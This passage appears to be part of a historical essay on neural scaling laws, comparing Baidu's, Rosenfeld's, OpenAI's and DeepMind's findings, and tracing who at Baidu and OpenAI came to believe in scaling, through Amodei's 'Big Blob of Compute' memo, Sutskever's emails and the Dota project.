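Hestness and colleagues tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took designs close to the best available and cut the training data into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. On each portion they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on examples held back from training. The experiments used about fifty years of graphics processor time.

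Their formula was

ε(m) ≈ αm^β

where ε is the error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is the exponent, which is negative because the error falls. It held for every task. β was about −0.07 for models that predict whole words, −0.09 for models that predict single characters, −0.13 for translation and −0.3 for images and speech.

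Changing the design of the network barely affected the slope. Two quite different designs of word-level model had almost the same exponent, and so did versions with two and four layers. With the character models, a different training procedure lowered the whole curve by about 5 per cent without changing its slope. A better design therefore brought a one-off gain, while more data kept improving results at a steady rate. The team concluded that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a laboratory can decide to collect more data and buy more computers.

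The power law applies only to the middle of the learning curve. Hestness and colleagues divided the curve into three regions:

- In the small-data region, the model has seen too little to do better than guess. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each of a thousand kinds of object, their image classifiers were wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time, as a random guesser would be.
- In the power-law region, the error follows the formula.
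- In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens, because some mistakes are unavoidable. Some of the labels in the data may be wrong, and no reader could always guess the next word of a novel.

The team reached the flat region on toy problems but never on a real task. A model that is too small produces a similar plateau much earlier. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until around 860 hours.

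Baidu's team also measured how fast the best model size grows with the amount of data, using a second power law. For most of the word models the exponent was about 0.69, so with ten times more data the best model was about five times larger. The exponent was 0.57 for images and between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models. Short accounts of Baidu's 2017 paper tend to leave out these measurements. But the team treated model size as something to adjust to the data, and it published no formula giving the error for an arbitrary combination of model size and data.

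The team mostly proposed engineering uses for the power laws. A developer whose results depart from the predicted line should suspect a fault in the training. Researchers can compare designs on small data sets and scale up only the best. Managers can estimate whether collecting more data is worth the cost, and chip designers can estimate how much computing power a target accuracy will require. The team did stress "the importance of continued computational scaling", and it pointed out that language models would need far more data to improve much. But it described language models as useful components of speech and translation systems, and didn't suggest building a single enormous one to do many jobs.

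### A joint formula from MIT

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published the joint formula for model size and data that Baidu's paper lacked. The first author was at MIT, and the paper appeared in September 2019. Writing N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of data, the core of the formula is

error ≈ a/D^α + b/N^β + c

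The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is from having too small a network, and c is the error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. The group applied another function to this expression to describe the small-data region, where the model does no better than chance.

It tested the formula on six collections of images and three of text. On the largest collection of text, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, it varied the amount of data by a factor of 32 and the size of the model by a factor of about 4,000, up to 41 million parameters. To test prediction, it fitted the formula only to small models and small data sets, then forecast the errors of larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, the fit used models up to a sixteenth of full size and at most an eighth of the data. The forecasts were off by an average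 of 4.5 per cent on ImageNet and 0.5 per cent in a similar test on the Wikipedia text.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how to reach a given error with the least computation. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and minimising that product at a fixed error means keeping N^β proportional to D^α. They didn't calculate the resulting growth rates, but these follow from their fitted exponents. For the Wikipedia text, α is 0.74 and β is 0.56, so the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.74/(0.74 + 0.56), or 0.57, and the data as compute to the power 0.43. This is closer to DeepMind's 2022 answer than OpenAI's rule was. The agreement may be partly luck, since the same calculation gives model-size exponents of 0.70 and 0.82 for the two smaller collections of text.

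### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) followed on 23 January 2020, according to the company's web page. The paper covered only language, and almost entirely the transformer. Its models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, a factor of about two million, and its datasets from 22 million to 23 billion word fragments taken from web pages. According to the note on contributions, Brown and three others built the fast version of the transformer, and Amodei gave guidance throughout. The paper thanks Clark, among others, for comments.

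They found three separate laws, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model:

- error ∝ N^−0.076 for parameters
- error ∝ D^−0.095 for data
- error ∝ C^−0.050 for training compute, provided that the developer divides the compute in the best way

Like Baidu, they found that design mattered much less than scale. Making a transformer much wider and shallower, with the same number of parameters, changed the error by only a few per cent.

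A joint formula covers the cases in which parameters and data are both scarce:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here L is the error, α_N and α_D are the sizes of the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The formula shows how a shortage of parameters or data limits the gain from adding more of the other. With OpenAI's fitted constants, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 23 billion word fragments should have an error of about 2.31. Ten times more data would lower it by only about 2 per cent, because the model is too small to make much use of it. Ten times more parameters would lower it by about 10 per cent, and ten times more of both by 17 per cent.

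The rule for dividing compute between model size and data came from a different formula, in which the error depends on model size and the number of training steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, which suggests adding data, yet OpenAI recommended using most of the extra compute for larger models. OpenAI had measured the data law by training until the error stopped falling, without counting the compute this took. Once compute was counted, long training looked wasteful. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times more compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. They also recommended stopping training early, while the error is still about 10 per cent above the level it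 would eventually reach.

They acknowledged that these laws must fail somewhere, because if the data grows so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower error than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion word fragments, but warned that this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is fairly generous to earlier work. It credits Banko and Brill, and another paper from 2001, with finding power laws between performance and dataset size. It calls Baidu's 2017 paper and a 2019 follow-up perhaps the closest work to its own, and cites Rosenfeld's group for a similar formula. A footnote says the Rosenfeld paper appeared after OpenAI had finished its own work. That footnote is the paper's only evidence about the order of events, and it comes from people with an interest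 in the answer.

Later writers have often been less careful. DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2022 that Kaplan's team "first showed a predictable relationship between model size and loss" over many orders of magnitude. This is true only if "many" means more than the 4,000-fold range that Rosenfeld's group covered. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) is fairer. It credits Baidu with early evidence of predictable scaling across tasks and OpenAI with the first systematic power laws in parameters, data and compute for language, but it leaves out Rosenfeld's group.

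### Ten times more data, ten times more parameters

The exponents are easier to compare as percentages. A tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^b, where b is the exponent.

| Team and task | What grows tenfold | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, predicting words | Data | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 14% |
| Baidu, predicting characters | Data | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 19% |
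| Baidu, translation | Data | Share of word fragments wrong | −0.128 | 26% |
| Baidu, speech | Data | Share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 50% |
| Baidu, images | Data | Share of pictures wrong | −0.309 | 51% |
| OpenAI, language | Data | Cross-entropy | −0.095 | 20% |
| OpenAI, language | Parameters | Cross-entropy | −0.076 | 16% |
| OpenAI, language | Compute | Cross-entropy | −0.050 | 11% |

Only rows that use the same measure of error are roughly comparable. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over many predictions. If it falls by a fifth, from 3.0 to 2.4, the typical probability of the right word rises from 5 per cent to 9. That improvement can't be converted into an equivalent drop in the share of misclassified pictures. The choice of measure can even change the exponent for a single set of models. When Hestness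 and colleagues counted an image classifier as right if any of its top five guesses was correct, the exponent went from −0.309 to −0.488.

Baidu's exponent for characters and OpenAI's for data are almost identical, though such close agreement is partly luck. The difference in units doesn't matter, since counting in characters instead of word fragments shifts a straight line without changing its slope. But the teams used different texts and different kinds of network, and neither subtracted a floor for irreducible error. Suppose that half of a total error of 2 is irreducible, and that ten times more data halves the rest, so the total falls to 1.5. A researcher who subtracts the floor reports an exponent of −0.30, and one who doesn't reports −0.125. The exponents of Rosenfeld's group, which are mostly above 0.5 in size, are so different largely because its formula subtracts a floor.

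Baidu's and OpenAI's results do agree on the general finding that language models improve along a shallow power law in data, by roughly 14 to 20 per cent for each tenfold increase. Someone who had read only Baidu's paper in 2018 could have forecast OpenAI's data curve reasonably well.

A reader who followed Baidu's results would have got the balance between model size and data wrong, according to OpenAI's findings. Baidu found that the best size for a word model grows as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so a model ten times larger goes with about 28 times as much data. OpenAI found that a model ten times larger needs only about 5.5 times as much data to avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training examples at the expense of new ones. Under OpenAI's rule for making the best use of a computing budget, the figure is just 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out the conflict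 themselves. Part of it arises because Baidu looked for the best model for a fixed collection of data and didn't count the computing needed for training. Even so, a developer using Baidu's curves would gather data faster than the model grows, while one using OpenAI's would enlarge the model and worry less about data.

### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the budget calculation at DeepMind with more than 400 models, which had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion word fragments. They estimated the best split between model size and training data in three ways: taking the lowest error that any run reached for each amount of compute, comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitting a formula to all the results. All three methods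 indicated that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with OpenAI's 0.73.

The two rules diverge quickly as compute grows. With a thousand times more compute, OpenAI's rule gives a model about 155 times larger, trained on about 6.5 times more text, while DeepMind's rule increases both about 32 times.

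DeepMind's fitted formula has the same form as the core of the one that Rosenfeld's group had published in 2019:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion word fragments. In the formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to the unavoidable error of 1.69, and its limited training data adds 0.25, so about five-sixths of the avoidable error came from too little text. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion word fragments. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60, and did better on nearly every task, though this was the only pair of models that tested the prediction at that scale.

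Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed OpenAI's result mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, which reduces the model's error. OpenAI used one schedule for runs of every length, so a model measured partway through a long run looked worse than it would have if the schedule had been planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had checked that the schedule hardly mattered for fully trained models, but their budget rule was about models whose training stops early. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

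*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the gap to a different choice, OpenAI's decision to leave embedding parameters out of its parameter counts. These parameters form the table that turns each word fragment into numbers, and OpenAI excluded them because the lines came out cleaner without them. The table is a small part of a large model, but in one of OpenAI's two-layer models it held about 6.4 million parameters, while the rest of the network held about 0.4 million. When the researchers simulated small models with DeepMind's formula and counted parameters as OpenAI had, they got roughly OpenAI's mistaken exponent. This is strong evidence for their explanation, though it doesn't rule out the learning rate as a further cause.

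The finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate DeepMind's work, lists other teams that found roughly the same thing, and one that found that better data lowers the amount of text needed per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the familiar ratio of about 20 word fragments per parameter stays constant only if the exponents for size and data are nearly equal. DeepMind's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are not quite equal. For a model of 67 billion parameters, one of its methods gives 1.5 trillion word fragments and another gives 4.1 trillion. The form of the law is also still open. *Skaling* (2026) combines OpenAI's formula with DeepMind's and arrives at a best ratio that differs from DeepMind's by up to a hundredfold for the largest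 training runs.

The mistake is evidence of OpenAI's influence, just as an error shared by two manuscripts is evidence that one scribe copied the other. After GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion word fragments, the builders of Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG trained models of similar or much larger size on 270 to 300 billion. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at a rival laboratory, developers were following Kaplan's paper and the way OpenAI had trained GPT-3. If each team had worked out the best balance of model size and data independently, they would have been less likely to settle on the same, insufficient amount of data. The pattern doesn't show how much of the influence came from the formula and how much from GPT-3, since a team could have copied the model's settings without reading about scaling laws.

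### Who can claim which insight

None of these groups can claim "bigger is better". Hestness and colleagues described it in 2017 as something people already widely believed.

Several groups deserve credit for the power law in data. Theorists had the form, and Cortes's group at Bell Labs used it to forecast the performance of neural networks. Baidu has the best claim to showing that it holds across the main tasks of modern deep learning, with exponents that the theory hadn't predicted. The Baidu team claimed to be first only in measuring these trends across a broad range of tasks, which seems right. OpenAI confirmed the law for transformers but has no claim to finding it first.

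Credit for the joint law should be divided, though it usually goes to OpenAI alone. Rosenfeld's group published the first modern formula that covered model size and data together, tested its forecasts and stated the condition for spending compute efficiently. OpenAI's researchers extended the measurements to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, showed how to forecast error from training compute, and gave developers a numerical rule for spending that compute. DeepMind supplied the first such rule that has roughly held up. Anthropic's statement that its founders "made this idea precise" is therefore fair for compute and for large language models, but its later phrase, "the discovery of scaling laws", overstates their contribution.

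The Rosenfeld and OpenAI papers appeared four months apart, whereas Baidu's came two years before OpenAI's, so the joint formula is the better candidate for a true multiple discovery. Rosenfeld's group was small and mostly academic, which suggests that finding the formula didn't require OpenAI's resources, although OpenAI probably needed them to test such a wide range of model sizes.

Writing these papers does not by itself earn anyone credit for the scaling bet or the public demonstration, and other laboratories built very large models without a scaling law. Some of the papers made a stronger case for a bet than others. Baidu's team offered a way to plan data collection and hardware, and Rosenfeld's offered a way to design networks with less computation. Kaplan and colleagues began by observing that people can express most reasoning tasks in language, and ended by suggesting that "big models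 may be more important than big data". OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later.

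## Testing whether OpenAI reached its view independently

People who think scaling was inevitable often point out that both Baidu and OpenAI discovered it. But if OpenAI's researchers got the idea from Baidu, their finding is not evidence that people unaware of Baidu's work would have discovered it too.

Two groups can make a discovery independently even if both have read the same earlier work, as long as that work did not contain the discovery. Newton and Leibniz had both studied earlier mathematicians' methods for finding tangents and areas, and they still count as independent discoverers of the calculus because that work did not contain it. The MIT group and OpenAI both cited Baidu's 2017 paper, but it had no joint law for model size and data, so they may well have found that law separately. The paper did contain the power law in data, so OpenAI can't claim that as an independent finding.

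The dispute about a race is mostly about the belief, which took hold at OpenAI by about 2017, that more computation would keep making AI better, and less about formulas. A few emails and one long memo survive from that time. The other evidence is recollection, often from people whose reputations now depend on having held this belief early.

### What Amodei took from Baidu

Amodei's first job in AI was at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. In a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that his views on scaling had formed gradually between 2014 and 2017, beginning with his work on speech. Baidu wanted to build the best speech recogniser it could, and had plenty of recordings and graphics processors. Amodei knew little about the field, so he tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and gave it new recordings instead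 of repeating the old ones, and he kept seeing the same patterns. He called this "beginner's luck". At first he assumed the patterns were specific to speech, and he didn't know that other researchers thought differently.

By this account, Amodei's job at Baidu mattered at least as much as Amodei himself. He contrasted it with the position of a young academic, who has to build a reputation with a clever new idea. At Baidu, anything that lowered the error counted as progress, so another newcomer with the same recordings and processors might have noticed the same thing.

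The speech paper that Amodei co-wrote in 2015 supports this part of his memory, since it reports that errors fell steadily as the data grew. In the full text of the Big Technology profile, *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Kantrowitz quotes Amodei as saying the work had a big impact on him because of its "very smooth trends".

Greg Diamos, who worked on the same speech system and later co-authored the 2017 power-law paper, remembers Amodei as a self-taught programmer who outworked everybody. He told AFP, in a profile carried by The Standard in October 2026, that Amodei had one of the strongest personalities on a team of 300 and readily argued over research directions with far more experienced people. Diamos thinks Amodei left because his disagreement with the company's direction had grown so large. Kantrowitz instead describes turf battles that broke up the laboratory. Both may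 be true, but neither account covers what the research arguments were about, so they don't show that Amodei was pressing Baidu to scale.

In Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*, Diamos recalls that the language models in the study served at the time as a sort of spell check for speech recognition. He dates the paper to 2016, a year too early. He also told Nutanix (2024), a software company's news site, that a "one-parameter equation" could fit the relationship the study found, but the published formula has two fitted constants. Both errors are small, but getting the year wrong could change who appears to have influenced whom.

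Diamos also has a stake in the answer. His MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*, credits him with discovering scaling laws and writing the first paper on them two years before OpenAI. He was one of the paper's nine authors, and Joel Hestness was the first author.

An interview that Diamos gave in June 2016, after Amodei had left, is a better guide to Baidu's thinking. He told AIwire (2016) that he hoped to see hardware within two decades that could train neural networks at 150 billion billion operations a second on 25 megawatts. At full speed, such a machine would train GPT-3 in about 35 minutes. So the laboratory's interest in enormous training runs outlasted Amodei's stay, and he can't have been its only source.

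While he was at Baidu, he may have learned from the speech team that scale improves results, or his simple experiments may have helped teach the team that. Either way, Baidu and OpenAI don't count as two independent discoverers of smooth improvement with scale, so anyone who argues that the discovery was inevitable needs a different second discoverer.

### Where Baidu's authors went next

The author lists of later papers show that other people who knew of the finding also left Baidu. Heewoo Jun, one of the nine authors of the 2017 paper, went to OpenAI. He co-authored Jukebox, a music-generating model that the company published in April 2020, and an October 2020 paper that extended OpenAI's scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. His co-authors on the second included Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown. But Jun is not an author of the January 2020 paper on language, so there is no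 good reason to think that he brought the idea with him, and OpenAI's researchers could read what Baidu had published.

Two of the nine people who wrote Baidu's paper, Sharan Narang (the second author) and Yanqi Zhou, went to Google. Both co-wrote Google's October 2019 paper on T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. Narang had also worked with Amodei and Diamos on the 2015 speech paper.

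These moves make it harder to treat any of the three companies as a separate test of whether different groups would have arrived at scaling independently. By late 2019 Google employed two people who had measured the power law, while OpenAI employed one who had seen the trend in speech. If Google had trained a model the size of GPT-3 first, a historian could have traced that model back to Baidu as well. But the moves also weaken the claim that OpenAI alone had the knowledge. The finding spread through publications and job changes, so removing any one person who knew about it would not have stopped it from spreading.

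### The Big Blob of Compute

In his second or third year at OpenAI, Amodei set out his view in a memo of more than 25 pages, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose published the first ten pages in autumn 2026.

Amodei argued in the memo that most AI researchers were being too clever, inventing an elaborate fix for each problem their models had when enlarging the model would work better. He wrote that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a "large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity", which a rich environment and a training process then shape. According to Roose, Amodei based this view mainly on the speech results at Baidu and the fact that animals with bigger brains are usually smarter.

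He explained the idea by describing how to make a snowflake. Nobody can build one with tweezers from bits of ice, but a snowflake will form by itself under the right conditions. Each condition stands for something in AI training:

| To grow a snowflake | To train a network |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | The training target |
| Enough raw material | Compute |
| A large enough chamber | Parameters |
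| The right temperature, pressure and humidity | The network's shape, and settings that keep its numbers stable |
| A long enough wait | The quantity of experience |

In the analogy, Amodei went further than "bigger is better" by writing that setting the conditions is the *only* way to make a snowflake. A researcher who accepted this would stop designing separate parts for reasoning or memory and spend the money on the chamber instead. The analogy is a version of the scaling hypothesis, but it includes no curve for predicting how much a larger chamber would help.

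Amodei applied the same reasoning to safety. Some researchers, including people at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to treat AI safety somewhat like cybersecurity, with complicated protocols to keep a model from misbehaving. Amodei thought this was micromanagement and preferred to get the general conditions right and let the model work out what was safe. Roose left out the rest of the memo because it is dense and technical, but he describes it as mainly a series of arguments with other safety researchers about why their approaches were wrong. More than half of the founding document of OpenAI's belief in scale may therefore be about safety, which is good evidence that Amodei did not see scale and safety as opposed.

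It doesn't show that his view of safety was right. By 2023 he was telling Patel that values are not guaranteed to emerge with scale, because a model that learns to predict the world learns facts, and facts don't determine what values it should have. This is compatible with the memo if the training target is meant to supply the values, but then choosing the target is most of the difficulty.

The memo's date is uncertain. Roose places it in 2017, before the first GPT. Amodei also gave the year as 2017 in *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview with Patel, but he added that GPT-1 "had just come out". OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of the months when Alec Radford was developing the model, which he also places in 2017. But if he wrote the memo after the release, he could have read Baidu's December 2017 power-law paper first.

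Amodei's memory of the memo's contents may also have shifted. In 2026 he recalled a list of seven things that matter: compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, training time, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions for numerical stability. The snowflake passage includes parameters, which are missing from this list, but not the breadth of the data. The thesis does mention a rich environment. But Amodei said in the same interview that models began to generalise well only in 2019, when OpenAI moved from fiction, for GPT-1, to a wide selection of web pages, for GPT-2. He may be remembering that later lesson about breadth as part of the memo.

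### Whether the memo started the race

If the memo started the AI race, as Roose suggests it may have, it did so indirectly. Amodei never published it, so it can't have persuaded Google or DeepMind. At most, it convinced people at OpenAI, and everyone else became convinced after seeing OpenAI's models.

The evidence for that first step is mixed. The early employees who told Roose that the memo had changed their minds had little obvious reason to flatter a man who now runs a rival company. But they were recalling a document from about nine years earlier that had since become famous, and their accounts don't show that it changed OpenAI's budget. A 2018 plan or request for machines that cited the memo would be much stronger evidence.

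Amodei's recollections make the memo look less decisive. He told Patel in 2026 that it was not about language models in particular, and that OpenAI was also working on games and robots at the time. He said in 2023 that he was convinced about language by Radford's GPT-1, which learned to predict text and could then do other tasks after a little extra training. Even in 2019, when he first saw language models scale, he put the chance that the idea would work at about 50 per cent. He told a16z, the venture capital firm, that GPT-2 gave him confidence. If Amodei still needed GPT-1 and GPT-2 to convince him after writing the memo, the memo alone probably didn't commit the laboratory to GPT-3.

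Roose told readers he hoped the memo would tempt them to buy his book. That is a reason to discount his sentence about the race, which makes the memo more exciting and which he hedged with "may", though not to doubt the text of the memo itself. Amodei declined to comment on the memo.

Amodei's later role at OpenAI is better evidence of his influence than the memo or anything else he wrote in 2017, and it gives critics a stronger case for holding him responsible for the scaling bet. Kantrowitz reports that OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power to build GPT-3.

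### What Sutskever and Brockman already believed

Ilya Sutskever had said something similar before OpenAI existed. In December 2014, while presenting a translation system he had helped build at Google, he promised on his closing slide that "success is guaranteed" for anyone who trains a very big network on a large data set. His claim was about tasks with plenty of examples to learn from, so it was narrower than the scaling hypothesis, but he made it around the time Amodei started at Baidu.

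Amodei credits Sutskever with the general idea. He recalled in 2023 that they met just before OpenAI began, and that one of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei had until then thought of his results as being about speech, and the remark convinced him that the pattern was broad. He says his own part over the following years was to formalise such ideas and put them together. So the memo drew on at least two sources, Baidu's experiments and Sutskever. Amodei had no obvious reason to credit Sutskever falsely, since Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Amodei left.

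Emails from the period suggest that Sutskever did not always believe in scaling. OpenAI (2024) released a selection of them during its legal fight with Elon Musk, including Sutskever's reports to Musk on the laboratory's progress. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote that they could not build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that huge computer clusters help but "play a less important role" than top people. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell.

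By 12 June 2017 he had changed his emphasis and attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months. A month later he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He asked for an increase from 600 processors to 5,000, and thought less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for human-level AI.

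In July 2017, Sutskever's theory still differed from the one in Amodei's memo. Sutskever compared a computer to a particle accelerator. Physicists need a big enough accelerator to discover how the universe works, but they still have to do the physics themselves. He listed several ideas that AI still lacked and expected researchers to find them once they could run large enough experiments in seven to ten days. In Amodei's snowflake analogy, nobody has to find the missing ideas. A laboratory could buy the same machines on either theory, so we couldn't tell from its purchases alone which one its leaders believed.

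In the emails, Sutskever gave reasons for the change. Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of compute to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had shown how to train one on 256 processors at almost 256 times the speed. He also cited OpenAI's own experiments with Dota 2, a complicated online battle game. He did not mention Amodei or a memo. OpenAI selected these emails, and redacted parts of them, to show that it had needed more money than a charity could raise, so they don't rule out that Amodei had been making the case in person. But they show that by the middle of 2017, when the memo may not yet have existed, a co-founder was demanding far more compute for reasons that any well-informed researcher could have given.

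Greg Brockman, another co-founder, traces the laboratory's change of mind to the Dota project. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI had observed the scaling hypothesis rather than set out to prove it. Two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, began by training a small player on 16 processor cores, then moved to 32. Almost every week, he said, they doubled the number of cores and performance doubled too, and they kept waiting for the gains to stop.

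Someone who helped run the company told this story years later, and it is suspiciously neat, but the June 2017 email supports the main part of it. Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 cores, which is six doublings from 16, and that adding more computers improved the results. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (8 November 2017), Brockman opened by talking about the hardware that would soon be available for neural networks. The website Frontier Voices reports, without giving a source, that he said the founders first expected a conceptual breakthrough and by 2017 saw compute as the main constraint. The claim is believable because Sutskever's emails show the same change in his thinking.

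The Dota result is the closest this history comes to an independent discovery of scaling. It came from a different kind of task, in which a program learns by playing against itself, and neither Pachocki nor Sidor had worked on speech at Baidu. But it was not fully independent, because Amodei was already at OpenAI and says he saw the same pattern appear in Dota. Because the result concerned games, a laboratory that had learned only from it might have spent its money on larger simulated worlds. Sutskever did expect human-level AI to come out of a "competitive multiagent simulation". Both Dota and Radford's language models may have been needed, the first to convince the founders to pay for compute and the second to give Amodei a better use for it.

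Rivalry influenced OpenAI's plans before it built any of the language models. Brockman started the Dota project in 2017 partly because he feared that bigger competitors such as DeepMind would leave OpenAI behind, according to Victor, a reporter at The Information. In his July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI. He told Musk that the laboratory needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". So Sutskever, a founder who never joined Anthropic, proposed in writing that OpenAI try to win on compute before Amodei wrote his memo.

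## Finding out who believed in scaling and who paid for it

Sutskever's emails show that by 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted far more computing power, but they don't show how unusual this was. Many people elsewhere had argued that more computation would improve AI. Whether one of them would have built GPT-3 depends on how committed they were to scaling. We can look for three levels of commitment, each of which leaves different evidence.

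- Saying that more computation helps. A dated essay, talk or forecast is enough to show this, and the speaker doesn't have to buy a computer.
- Building large models for a product or a benchmark (a standard test on which laboratories compare their systems). The evidence is a finished model with a stated job, such as translation. The builders can check whether the extra size improved the translations, and stop if it didn't.
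- Making the scaling bet, without knowing what the model will be good for. The evidence is in budgets: how much of its computing power an organisation gave to the model, what it gave up, and how far the model went beyond anything that people already knew to work.

The share of its resources that an organisation spent on scaling shows how much it bet better than the total does. Google could have paid for GPT-3's training many times over, while OpenAI reportedly devoted at least half of its computing power to the model.

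### People who said it early

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes Moravec's forecasts. In 1998 Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to get there sooner, but thought their owners would keep them for work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines.

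Branwen considers Moravec vindicated. The 2012 ImageNet winner fits the forecast well, since it ran on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. GPT-3 fits less well, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it long before a $1,000 machine could have done the job. Moravec's forecast of when AI would become cheap doesn't address the dispute about OpenAI, which is over who would pay for AI while it was still expensive.

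The database researcher Jim Gray looked at similar figures in 1999 and drew the opposite conclusion. If hardware were enough, he joked, supercomputers should start to show intelligence "any day now". They didn't, so he thought researchers were missing something fundamental. Branwen answers that nobody had let neural network researchers tie up a supercomputer for years. Both explanations fitted the evidence available in 1999.

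In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that in language tasks such as translation, simple statistical models with a huge amount of text beat elaborate models with less. They wrote mostly about programs that count words and phrases, and they wanted more data rather than bigger networks. Norvig had tried neural networks as a graduate student, in about 1981, after Hinton gave a talk at Berkeley. In an interview that Branwen quotes, Norvig recalled that the first real problem he and his friends tried ran overnight and then for another day without success, and that they went back to other methods. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics processor could do the same amount of computing in under a millisecond.

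The best-known statement of the idea is "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, published in March 2019. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI history that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Andrews (2026), in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, calls this the qualitative version of OpenAI's scaling laws. But Sutton's examples included chess, where the extra computation went into searching more moves, and a reader could follow his advice without training a language model. The essay also appeared a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it isn't evidence that anyone foresaw that model.

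By 2017 the general idea that scale matters was ordinary enough to open a technical paper. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) said that exploiting scale "has been central to the success of deep learning", citing, among other evidence, the speech paper that Amodei had co-written at Baidu. The 2017 paper came from Google Brain, and its co-authors included Hinton and Jeff Dean, two of the most senior people there. So belief in scale in this loose sense doesn't distinguish OpenAI from its main rival.

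### Large models up to the middle of 2020

Several companies had also built large language models. In the table, a dense model uses all its parameters on every input, and a sparse model uses only some.

| Date | Organisation and model | Parameters | Type | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Google, mixture-of-experts model | Up to 137 billion | Sparse | Language modelling and translation benchmarks |
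| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Dense | Testing whether text prediction teaches other tasks |
| September 2019 | Nvidia, Megatron-LM | 8 billion | Dense | Showing how to split a model across many graphics processors |
| October 2019 | Google, T5 | 11 billion | Dense | Comparing training methods on language benchmarks |
| January 2020 | Google, Meena | 2.6 billion | Dense | A chatbot |
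| February 2020 | Microsoft, Turing-NLG | 17 billion | Dense | Summaries, answers and help with writing |
| May 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | 175 billion | Dense | Testing whether a model can learn tasks from a few examples |
| June 2020 | Google, GShard | 600 billion | Sparse | Translation from 100 languages into English |

In the year after GPT-2, the largest dense language model grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, and OpenAI built none of the models in between. This is good evidence that OpenAI's rivals could build large models and wanted to. Google's T5 paper concluded that size was an important source of progress.

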